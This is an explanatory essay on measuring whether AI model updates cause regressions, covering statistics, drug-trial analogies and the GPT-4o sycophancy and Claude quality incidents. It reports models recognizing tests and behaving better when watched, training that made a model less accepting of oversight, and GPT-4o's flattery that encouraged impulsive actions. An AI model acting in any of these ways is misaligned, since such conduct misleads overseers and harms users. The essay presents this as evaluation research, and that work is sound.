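Researchers call an answer that goes from right to wrong a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from two generations of Qwen, a family of open models. The older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the newer one, though better on average, chose the howler monkey.

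Even before today's chatbots, an update could raise a model's average score while lowering its scores on some examples. In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied six updates to commercial AI services between 2020 and 2022. GPT-3's average question-answering score rose by about 4 points on a 100-point scale after OpenAI updated the model. Scores improved on 21.2% of the examples and fell on 14%.

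Eyuboglu and colleagues proposed that companies publish a ChangeList with each update, naming the kinds of input on which the product had improved or declined. Their own lists included 63 groups of inputs with a statistically significant decline. For example, Google's image tagger became 17.7 points less accurate at tagging people in black-and-white photos. A newspaper that used the tagger to search its archive would care much more about that decline than about average accuracy.

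Flips are easy to miscount because some answers change by chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions of Meta's Llama model the same 2,000 questions ten times each and compared the results with a single run of each version. The single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those showed no reliable change across the repeated runs. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. A lab that counts flips from one reply per question will therefore include some chance changes and miss many reliable ones.

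Usama and Qadir trained two open models on medical or legal questions, then tested them on subjects the training wasn't meant to affect. Accuracy moved by at most 1.3 points, but 7% to 13% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Rerunning an unchanged model altered fewer than 1% of its answers, so chance explains little of the switching.

An update is meant to change something, so a lab can't demand that it change nothing. Usama and Qadir suggest that the developer commit, before training, to a description of the inputs it intends to affect, then count the changed answers on all other inputs. This requires no answer key, because the developer only compares the two versions' choices. Most updates trained in the usual way changed too many answers to meet a 5% limit. Many passed when training also rewarded the new model for matching the old one's choices on a broad set of questions.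 Because the count includes improvements as well as losses, it measures how far an update's effects spread but can't show whether they were harmful.

Sheng and Lu tested several ways to predict which answers an update will flip, including the new model's confidence in its answer, and found none that worked best across tasks and updates. Labs therefore still have to test the kinds of questions their users depend on.

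### Could the test have found a difference?

In drug research, assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to distinguish a better treatment from a worse one. Suppose a trial compares a new antidepressant with an established one, and both groups of patients improve equally. Both drugs may work. But it's also possible that the patients were only mildly ill, or skipped their pills, or the doctors rated them carelessly, and that the trial would have found no difference between the established drug and a placebo either. Trials of effective antidepressants often fail to distinguish them from a placebo.

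Carelessness in a non-inferiority trial can help the company testing a new drug, because it makes differences between that drug and the established one harder to detect. It usually hurts a company trying to prove its drug is better, for the same reason. Where it is ethical, researchers can add a placebo group. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a difference.

An AI lab can do the equivalent much more easily, because it can make a worse model on purpose without harming any patients. It can also start with a null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model. Usama and Qadir found that grouping requests differently on the server changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's replies in open-ended chat. A lab could therefore conclude very little from the fact alone that 15% of chat replies differed after an update.

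Williams and colleagues ran a similar check by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The rates of bad behavior should have matched those in real traffic, but some were far off. Most of their largest forecasting errors came from this mismatch between the simulation and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked.

A null test reveals false alarms but not missed problems. A judge that approved every reply would pass it. To find out what a suite misses, programmers use mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in a program, such as changing "greater than" to "less than", and reruns the tests. If every test still passes, the suite has a gap. Chishti and colleagues list mutation testing among the techniques that test suites for language models lack. A lab could try a simple form of it by adding an instruction to the system prompt, such as "praise the user's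 idea before answering", and checking whether the model's sycophancy score rises.

### Models made worse by known amounts

In October 2026, Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, trained two small open models to be worse in measured steps. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before answering, while Llama 3.1 8B answers directly. Each training set contained 6,000 medical questions with answers, and the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. Using the model trained only on correct answers as the baseline separated the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of the extra training.

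None of the main test questions was about medicine. They came in three groups, which Kaplan calls batteries:

- **Self-interest:** 30 questions about whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task required, each in six wordings.
- **Oversight:** 30 questions about whether it would accept being stopped or modified, also in six wordings.
- **Harmful requests:** 35 requests that it should refuse.

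Another AI model classified the replies. As a null test, every version answered every question twice. In 40 such tests on the self-interest battery, the two samples differed by an average of 0.6 points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero twice, as expected by chance. With reasoning on, that battery could detect a drop of about 3 points 80% of the time. With reasoning off, and for Llama, a drop had to be about 6.5 to 11 points to be detected that often. The smaller battery of harmful requests could detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points.

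A preliminary run shows how one overall score can hide a regression. The run compared the baseline with a version of Qwen trained only on harmful answers, using questions about seven kinds of behavior. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points and the oversight score by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two behaviors, because picking the largest effects from a noisy run tends to exaggerate them. On the new questions, the self-interest score fell by about 12 points.

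Switching the reasoning off produced the most important result. The table shows how much less often each model gave the acceptable answer on self-interest than at its own baseline.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
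| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75%, a tester who left reasoning on would have detected no change, and Kaplan calculated that any change was within about 3 points, which is a good result by the standards of a non-inferiority test. But the same model was 30 points worse with reasoning off, and it gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions instead of 2%. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the acceptable answer nearly every time, so its results varied little and the test was most precise in the setting where it missed the change.

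Even a little reasoning hid most of the effect. In a separate run at the 75% level, the drop was about 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning (roughly a few sentences). Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, and that reasoning restores the influence of its earlier safety training. Whatever the cause, a lab that tests only the default reasoning setting can't rule out regressions at other settings. This matters when companies adjust reasoning after release, as OpenAI did when it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking in January 2026.

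Training on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points from the original model's, and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off. These comparisons were not planned, but they suggest that a harmless-looking update can weaken refusals. Kaplan deliberately uses a baseline that removes this effect. Users would still experience it, so a no-regression claim should compare the update with the version they had before.

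The study covers only two small models and a few kinds of behavior, all in chat, and most of the training runs were not repeated. Readings varied by up to 3 points between servers. The damage came from deliberately harmful training data, and few company updates would use similar data. A suite that catches one planted fault may also miss another. To support a claim about sycophancy, a lab would need to train versions of its model on data with known shares of flattering replies and show which versions its suite could detect.

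### When the judge is wrong

The model under test may be more capable than its judge. Kaplan argues that this matters less for a before-and-after comparison, because biases that affect both versions equally cancel out.

They cancel only in part. Let s be the share of bad replies that the judge catches, and f the share of good replies that it wrongly marks as bad. If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of bad replies before and after the update, then:

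measured change = (s − f) × (p₂ − p₁)

A judge's false alarms mostly cancel out when you subtract the old model's rate from the new model's, but its misses make the measured change smaller than the real one. If a judge catches only a fifth of sycophantic replies and never raises a false alarm, a rise from 5% to 10% will look like a rise from 1% to 2%. With enough data, the update would pass a test that allows a 2-point rise, even though the real rise was 5 points. Kaplan's medical classifier caught 77% of answers known to be harmful, so the true rates of harmful advice were probably higher than the reported ones.

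The formula also assumes that s and f stay the same after the update, but they may change if the judge reacts to a change in style. Kaplan cites the null test as evidence that biases cancel, but both samples in a null test come from the same model and share its style. A better check would be to have people grade a sample of replies from each version, without knowing which is which, and then compare the judge's error rates on the two samples.

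### When the model recognizes the test

A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It labeled 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional test suites as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real traffic and 5.1% of those from replays.

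Comparing two versions helps if both recognize the test equally often and react in the same way. In Kaplan's study, the questions that looked most like tests did not show smaller changes than the others, which is somewhat reassuring. But an update can also change how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested. In the same study, Qwen's reasoning did so on 11% to 15% of questions both before and after the medical training, and on 34% after training on risky financial advice. If a new version recognizes more tests and behaves better on them, its score can improve while its behavior with real users gets worse.

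Comparing the two versions' scores can't reveal a regression if both versions recognize every test and behave perfectly on it, because the scores will be equal however the versions behave elsewhere. Replayed conversations are the best available remedy, since models rarely take them for tests. But they contain too few examples of the rarest harms, so labs still test for those harms with prompts that a model can easily recognize as tests.

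## How small losses add up across measures and updates

Suppose a company tests an update on 20 behaviors, using a 5% significance test for a drop on each. If the update changes nothing and the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With nine measures, the number of disallowed-content categories in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparison, the chance would be 37%. A single significant drop in a long list of results is therefore weak evidence of a regression.

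The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the tests, giving each a threshold of 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but it also makes real regressions harder to detect. In the earlier example with 500 replies per version, the correction would cut the company's chance of detecting the 2-point rise from 27% to about 5%. Being strict about false alarms therefore helps a company that hopes to report no significant regressions.

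Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. If all 20 measures must pass and each test has 80% power, a harmless update passes only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). For an 80% chance of passing, each test needs about 99% power, which takes roughly 2.5 times the data. With a 5% rate and a 1-point margin, each measure then needs about 15,000 replies per version instead of 5,900. Both problems are milder when the measures tend to rise and fall together.

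### When to correct for multiple tests

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a product change when it tracks several metrics. An A/B test gives two versions of a product to random groups of users. Spotify chooses success metrics, which the change is meant to improve, and guardrail metrics, which the change must not worsen by more than a set margin. For example, a change might be meant to increase the minutes of music people play, while podcast minutes serve as a guardrail. In the simple form of the rule, Spotify releases the change only if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test.

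Each success metric gives the company another chance of a false success, so it has to divide the 5% among the metrics. The guardrails need no such correction. An update that worsens one guardrail by the full margin has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and requiring it to pass others cannot raise its chance of release. But extra guardrails make a good update more likely to fail, so the company has to raise the power of each test. Schultzberg and colleagues set that power at 1 − β/(G + 1), where G is the number of guardrails and β is the tolerated failure rate.

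This exemption holds only if the company commits to all the guardrails in advance. If it instead runs 20 independent tests and announces whichever ones the update passes, an update that is worse by the full margin on all 20 still has a 64% chance of passing at least one. A published list of upper bounds also needs a correction, because each 95% bound has a 5% chance of being too low. To be 95% confident that all 20 bounds hold, the company should multiply each standard error by about 2.81 instead of 1.645.

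Spotify's full rule also blocks a change if any metric is significantly worse, even by less than the margin. This would stop the update in the earlier 50,000-reply example, which passed despite a clear half-point rise in sycophancy. The extra tests need a correction for false alarms, because 20 uncorrected tests could block 64% of harmless updates no matter how much data the company collected. The combination suits a no-regression claim because it rules out large losses and keeps the company from overlooking a small loss that is clear in its own data.

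### Bio-creep

Even a careful test of each update can allow a large decline over a series of them. Suppose a chatbot is sycophantic in 5% of replies, and each update raises the rate by half a percentage point. The company passes an update if it can rule out a rise of 1 point or more from the previous version. After ten updates the rate is 10%, yet every update could have passed, and the company's claim about each one could be true. More data would not help, because it would make each of these updates more likely to pass.

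Statisticians call this buildup of small losses bio-creep, a term from drug research. If drug B is slightly worse than drug A but passes a non-inferiority trial against it, and drug C then passes the same kind of trial against B, repeated approvals could eventually lead to drugs no better than a placebo. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, trace the concern to a 2003 paper by D'Agostino and colleagues. Members of Congress later asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to investigate. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) found that 43 of 175 new drug applications included non-inferiority trials. GAO found no evidence of bio-creep, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010).

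Other evidence from real trials is mixed. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 registered trials and found that the new treatments did slightly better than the old ones on average. But Gladstone and Vach calculated that the margins in 174 trials gave limited protection. If 69% of the treatments entering such trials were truly worse than the standard, a treatment that passed the median trial would have a 56% chance of being worse. The 56% figure depends on the assumed 69%, which nobody can observe directly.

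Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of 11 trials to find out what causes bio-creep. Bio-creep was rare when each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. It became more common when the share of patients who could benefit from this type of drug fell steadily from 95% to 45%. In the worst of these settings, 16% of the chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug.

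The results also depended on whether the quality of new drugs was tied to the current standard. In one setting with a falling share of patients who could benefit, no chain approved an ineffective drug when the new drugs came from a fixed range of quality. When the new drugs tended to be slightly worse than the current standard, 23% of chains approved one. Chatbot updates are closer to the second case because companies usually build them from the current version, so a loss in one update can carry over into the next. Companies also update chatbots far more often than doctors adopt a new standard drug.

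### Which earlier version to compare with

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same danger in software that diagnoses patients. They scored each version on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it correctly flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. The requirement to improve at least one measure was meant to stop manufacturers from changing a product for the sake of change.

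Even under this rule, a series of acceptable updates can make a product worse on both endpoints. In one simulation, each update lost 2.5 points (half the margin) on one endpoint and gained 1.25 points on the other, and the endpoints swapped places with each update. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but after two updates both endpoints were 1.25 points below where they started. After eight, both were down 5 points, the full margin.

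Feng and colleagues compared several policies for approving updates:

- **Last version:** the update must be acceptable compared with the most recently approved version.
- **First version:** it must be acceptable compared with the original.
- **All versions:** it must be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and a budget limits the total risk of error.
- **All versions, refillable budget:** the same, but the manufacturer earns more budget when it proves an improvement.

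The simulations also included a manufacturer that released every update and one that released none. Each simulation ran 50 times, with new patient data arriving at every step. The table averages sensitivity and specificity.

| Policy | Steady decline: final score | Alternating gains and losses: final score | Rapid improvement: average score over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last version | 72% | 80% | 77% |
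| First version | 78% | 75% | 78% |
| All versions | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| All versions, refillable budget | 78% | 80% | 76% |
| Release everything | No better than chance | 71% | 79% |
| Never update | 79% | 70% | 68% |

In the steady-decline case, comparing with only the last version let through almost nine updates on average, and the product ended about 7 points below where it began. Comparing with the first version prevented most of that loss, but it failed when the proposed updates alternated between runs of improvement and runs of decline, because a product that had improved well beyond the original could lose most of those gains and still pass. Only the policies that used all approved versions worked in both cases.

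The baseline matters in the same way for chatbots, as OpenAI's two comparisons for GPT-5.1 Instant showed. If a company compares each update only with its predecessor, it needs a margin of 0.1 points per update to keep the total rise over ten updates below 1 point. That requires about 587,000 replies per version. Comparing the latest version directly with the one from ten updates ago, with a 1-point margin, requires about 5,900.

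This works only if the older version remains available and the company runs it on any tests added since. OpenAI did something similar when it ran its new emotional-reliance test on the August version of GPT-5. *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article on migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing margins partly on the original trials against a placebo rather than only on the latest comparison between drugs.

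### An error budget for a series of updates

Comparing with the right versions doesn't remove the risk of chance errors. Even if each test has only a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable update, a manufacturer that proposes many of them will eventually get one through. The all-versions policy limits this risk with a budget, in five steps:

1. The manufacturer sets a total budget, A, and a window of time over which it applies. In the simulations, A was 0.2 and the window was 15 steps.
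2. When it proposes an update, it assigns part of the budget to that update's tests. This part, α, is the largest chance it will accept of approving the update if it is unacceptable.
3. It compares the update with each approved version, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. Each comparison can use the full α because the update has to pass them all, as with Spotify's guardrails.
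4. If the results are unclear, it can wait for more patient data and test again, up to a deadline. It has to divide α among these repeated looks.
5. Once the test is far enough in the past to fall outside the window, α returns to the budget.

At every step, the amounts assigned within the current window must satisfy:

α₁ + α₂ + … + αₖ ≤ A

Since each α limits the chance of one bad approval, their sum limits the expected number of bad approvals in the window. With A set at 0.2, the manufacturer should expect at most one bad approval for every five windows. If it proposed an update at every step and divided the budget equally, each update would be tested at an α of about 0.013. A test that strict needs about 50% more data than a single test at the 5% level to have the same power.

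A longer window gives a stronger guarantee but leaves less budget for each update. With an infinite window, the manufacturer never gets any budget back and eventually can't approve anything. For products that change indefinitely, Feng and colleagues suggest using the automatic policy for routine updates, with a full expert review every couple of years.

The refillable version allows more bad approvals when the manufacturer has proved more improvements. Ordinary approvals don't count as improvements, because a manufacturer could collect them by switching back and forth between two nearly identical versions of its product.

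### When the users change

The budget's guarantee depends on the versions' relative performance staying about the same over time. In another simulation, relative performance rose and fell in cycles, so updates that were worse on average sometimes looked better. The all-versions policy ended with a score of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. A chatbot could face a similar problem if a version was tested mostly on office work during term time, then served many more students during exams.

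*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) offers a method for gradual changes of this kind. It starts with many approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that would have performed best on recent data. The software can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. As long as the population doesn't change too much from one step to the next, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a margin. The method also works when the software affects its users, for example by leading doctors to trust it more.

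A chatbot company would struggle to meet two of the requirements. The method needs a correct answer for every monitored case, but nobody has an agreed answer to whether each reply was too flattering. It also needs an acceptable way to decline to answer. A diagnostic program can leave a scan to a doctor, but a chatbot that often declined would seem to have regressed. The guarantee covers only the average over the whole period, so several good months could offset a bad one. A company can still apply the simpler lesson by rerunning old and new versions on recent conversations instead of relying on last year's comparison.

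### When the company reuses the test

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues simulated a developer who tested 50 updates on the same 100 cases, to measure how much damage a developer can do by tuning updates to a fixed test. The original model was already the best possible, so every update made it worse. The developer adjusted parts of the model that had no real connection to the outcome and, whenever an update passed, pushed further in the same direction.

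With no correction for reuse, the developer got at least one worse model approved 75% of the time. The tests indicated an improvement of at least 0.02 in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, but the AUC had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. This developer was trying to exploit a very small test set, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to normal practice. But a lab that sees detailed scores after every training run learns much more about its test than this developer, who was told only whether each update had passed.

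Telling the developer only yes or no after each test is part of the remedy, because it limits how much each result can influence the next update. The tester then has to allow for every update the developer might have proposed after each possible series of answers. For 15 updates there are 32,767 possibilities, and dividing the error budget equally among them would leave almost nothing for each test. Instead, whenever an update was approved, the researchers passed its share of the budget on to later tests. They also accounted for the similarity between successive models. In a simulation with mostly helpful updates, their best method approved an average of 5.5 of the 15, compared with 2 under the standard correction. It also kept the chance of approving any worse model to 10% in the first simulation.

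An AI company could give one team a private test set and have that team tell the developers only whether an update passed. If an update failed, though, the developers wouldn't know what to fix. The company could also give them an open test set for diagnosing problems and use the private one only for the final decision.

### Does comparing with every past version block useful updates?

In the simulations, the all-versions policy mostly delayed good updates rather than keeping them from users. When every proposed update was a large improvement, its average score over the run was 75%, compared with 77% for the last-version policy and 79% for releasing everything. All three ended at about 80%. In a separate simulation, where the manufacturer kept retraining a model on new data, the final scores were within a point of each other, although releasing everything produced much better scores along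 the way. By contrast, in the steady decline simulation, the last-version policy ended about 6 points below the all-versions policy.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often a company's updates do harm. If nearly all of them help, users lose more from waiting than they gain in protection. The simulations also used only two endpoints. The rule would be harder to satisfy for a chatbot with dozens of measures, because a new version would have to come within a margin of the best past score on every one, even if no single version had achieved all those scores. A company that deliberately gave up some accuracy for speed, as OpenAI may have done when it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking, might never satisfy the rule again.

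This objection is serious if the rule decides what a company may release, but much weaker if the rule decides only what the company may claim. If an update scores worse than an old version on one measure, the company can still release it, tell users which measure fell, by how much and since which version, and start a new series of comparisons from that update. Users would get the improvement without delay, and the company would lose only the right to claim that nothing had got worse.

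## How labs review an update before release, and what the reviews missed

A company deciding whether to release an update has test scores and the opinions of people who have tried the new version, and the two can conflict. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, describes one such conflict and explains how the company reviewed changes to ChatGPT's models. It appeared days after OpenAI withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o.

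OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. It often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model and ran four kinds of checks on it.

### OpenAI's four checks

Offline evaluations run the new model on stored prompts, without users. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Such tests can detect little beyond the loss of skills that someone has written a test for. OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model and did not name a score that would stop a launch.

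OpenAI's internal experts also talked to each new model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". They could notice an odd tone that no test measured, but their impressions couldn't show how often a problem occurred. They also knew OpenAI's rules for model behavior thoroughly, so they weren't typical users. Their doubts could influence a launch decision, but in April 2025 OpenAI launched an update despite them.

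Safety evaluations were the only checks that OpenAI described as blocking. They mostly covered malicious use and answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also looked for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and had people try to break the model's safeguards. It tested for deception and hallucination (presenting false information as fact) mainly to track progress. A model could therefore flatter ordinary users and still pass every blocking test.

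The last check was an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Such a test shows what people like when they use the model for real requests, but it can't reveal a harm that they enjoy or notice only later. OpenAI ran these tests on models it already believed were improvements and counted good results in favor of a launch.

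### Staged release, ablation and rollback

Companies can also limit the damage from faults their tests miss by releasing an update in stages. In a staged rollout, a company gives the update to a small share of users, often called a canary group, and expands the share if nothing goes wrong. This can expose faults that occur only on live systems, but the company still has to monitor the right signal. A fault could also still affect many people, since even 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 was 5 million people.

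A soak period is a minimum wait before the next stage. It helps catch faults that take time to appear, such as one that affects only conversations resumed after a long break.

A company can test changes to a system prompt with an ablation, which means removing one line, rerunning the tests and comparing the scores. Ablation shows what a line does when all the others are present. If two lines each make answers too short, removing either one may change nothing, and a tester could wrongly conclude that both are harmless.

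A rollback restores the previous version, which the company must have kept ready to run. It also removes any improvements that came with the update.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It was trying to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Testing the changes separately might therefore not have revealed the problem.

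Before launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company had not told testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model imitates the user, but did not yet use that research in its launch decisions.

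OpenAI released the update because of the positive numbers, despite the testers' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call". The decision is easier to criticize in hindsight. OpenAI did not disclose how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and a company that stopped every launch over a vague impression might release very little. But OpenAI could have checked the testers' impression by measuring how often each version gave sycophantic replies. If the update had raised the share from 5% to 15%, for example, about 140 replies from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

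A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI judged these tests partly by thumbs ratings, and it had just started rewarding the model for the same ratings in training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the result then looks like an improvement in a test that relies on ratings.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the model, which was endorsing users' doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce this behavior, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The first users to receive the update had it for about five days. OpenAI had not announced the update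 in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

The GPT-4o problem began in training. A few months later, faults in the serving software made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (17 September 2025) traced users' complaints to three overlapping bugs.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same exchange were likely to go there too, so some users were affected much more than average.

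The second bug came from a faulty setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious syntax errors in code.

The third bug was harder to find. Claude picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the most probable ones. To save time, Anthropic's TPU servers used an approximate method to find those tokens. A fault in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround that Anthropic had added in December 2024 for a different problem happened to hide the fault. On 26 August Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed that other problem.

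According to the same postmortem, Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements before such changes, and its engineers ran spot checks and released to canary groups first. These checks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. With the third bug, the same prompt could also work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether a debugging tool was switched on.

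The routing bug was hard to see in an average. Suppose 5% of ordinary requests fail and misrouting raises that to 25%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.16 points, and a company would need about 300,000 replies from before the change and as many from after it to detect the rise 80% of the time. In the worst hour, fewer than 1,000 of each would be enough. Comparing replies from the two types of server would require only about 50 from each.

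Users noticed first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only when the complaints became more frequent and persistent later in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's server change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

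Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach all of Amazon's Bedrock service until 18 September. On 2 September it reversed the change that caused the stray characters. It reversed the third change for the Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

While these repairs were under way, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, described the routing bug as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was accurate for most of the period. But the postmortem later disclosed that about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users when each user sends many. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a person who sent 50 would have about a one in three chance of having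 at least one misrouted.

Mike Hearn, a commenter in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), objected that Anthropic seemed to have no unit tests, which check a small piece of code for an exact result, and that it planned to rely even more on evaluations of the model. His criticism is persuasive for the third bug, because the question of which token has the highest probability has only one right answer. Engineers can check the fast method against an exact calculation without needing statistics, but they would have to try many combinations of settings because the fault appeared only in some.

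### The Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had got worse, and some analysed their own session logs to show it. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The changes did not affect developers who used the models directly through the API.

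On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks", so Anthropic knew about the loss and judged it acceptable. It explained the change in a message inside the product. The tests could not show how much users would mind. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

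On 26 March Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. When a user returned, the program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools.

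This change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug occurred only when someone resumed an idle session. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

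The third change, on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. After several weeks of testing, Anthropic had found "no regressions in the set of evaluations we ran". While investigating the complaints, it ran ablations with a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

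The two findings are compatible because the earlier one applied only to the original tests. Even a suitable test might have been too small. If the 3% drop means three percentage points, and one task in ten passed under one prompt but failed under the other, a paired comparison would need about 870 tasks to detect the drop 80% of the time.

Anthropic did not report how many evaluations were in the broader set or how much the score varied by chance, so the 3% drop could be a false alarm. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared in two models, although both were scored on the same test. InfoQ (2026) described the result as "a 3% quality drop", which makes it sound like a measurement of the whole product.

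Anthropic was right to act on the result anyway. Removing one line took little work, and leaving it in place while collecting stronger evidence would have risked more bad answers. A company can reasonably demand much less evidence to reverse a change than to announce that it did no harm.

| Change | Evidence at release | What it missed | Who noticed | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Good offline and A/B results; some testers uneasy | Sycophancy, which no release test measured | OpenAI, from early use and user feedback | About 5 days |
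| Claude: wrong servers | Anthropic's usual checks | A fault in live routing | Users | 30 days; longer on Bedrock |
| Claude: stray characters | Usual checks | Occasional corrupted tokens | Users | 8 days |
| Claude: token selection | Usual checks | A compiler fault that an old workaround had hidden | Users | 9 days for Haiku 3.5, 17 for Opus 3 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | Tests showing a slight loss | How much users would mind | Users | 34 days |
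| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Code reviews, software tests, staff use | Sessions resumed after an hour | Users | 15 days |
| Claude Code: word limits | Weeks of tests with no regression | A drop on an evaluation outside the original set | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 4 days |

### What the companies promised

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early in an "alpha phase", and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

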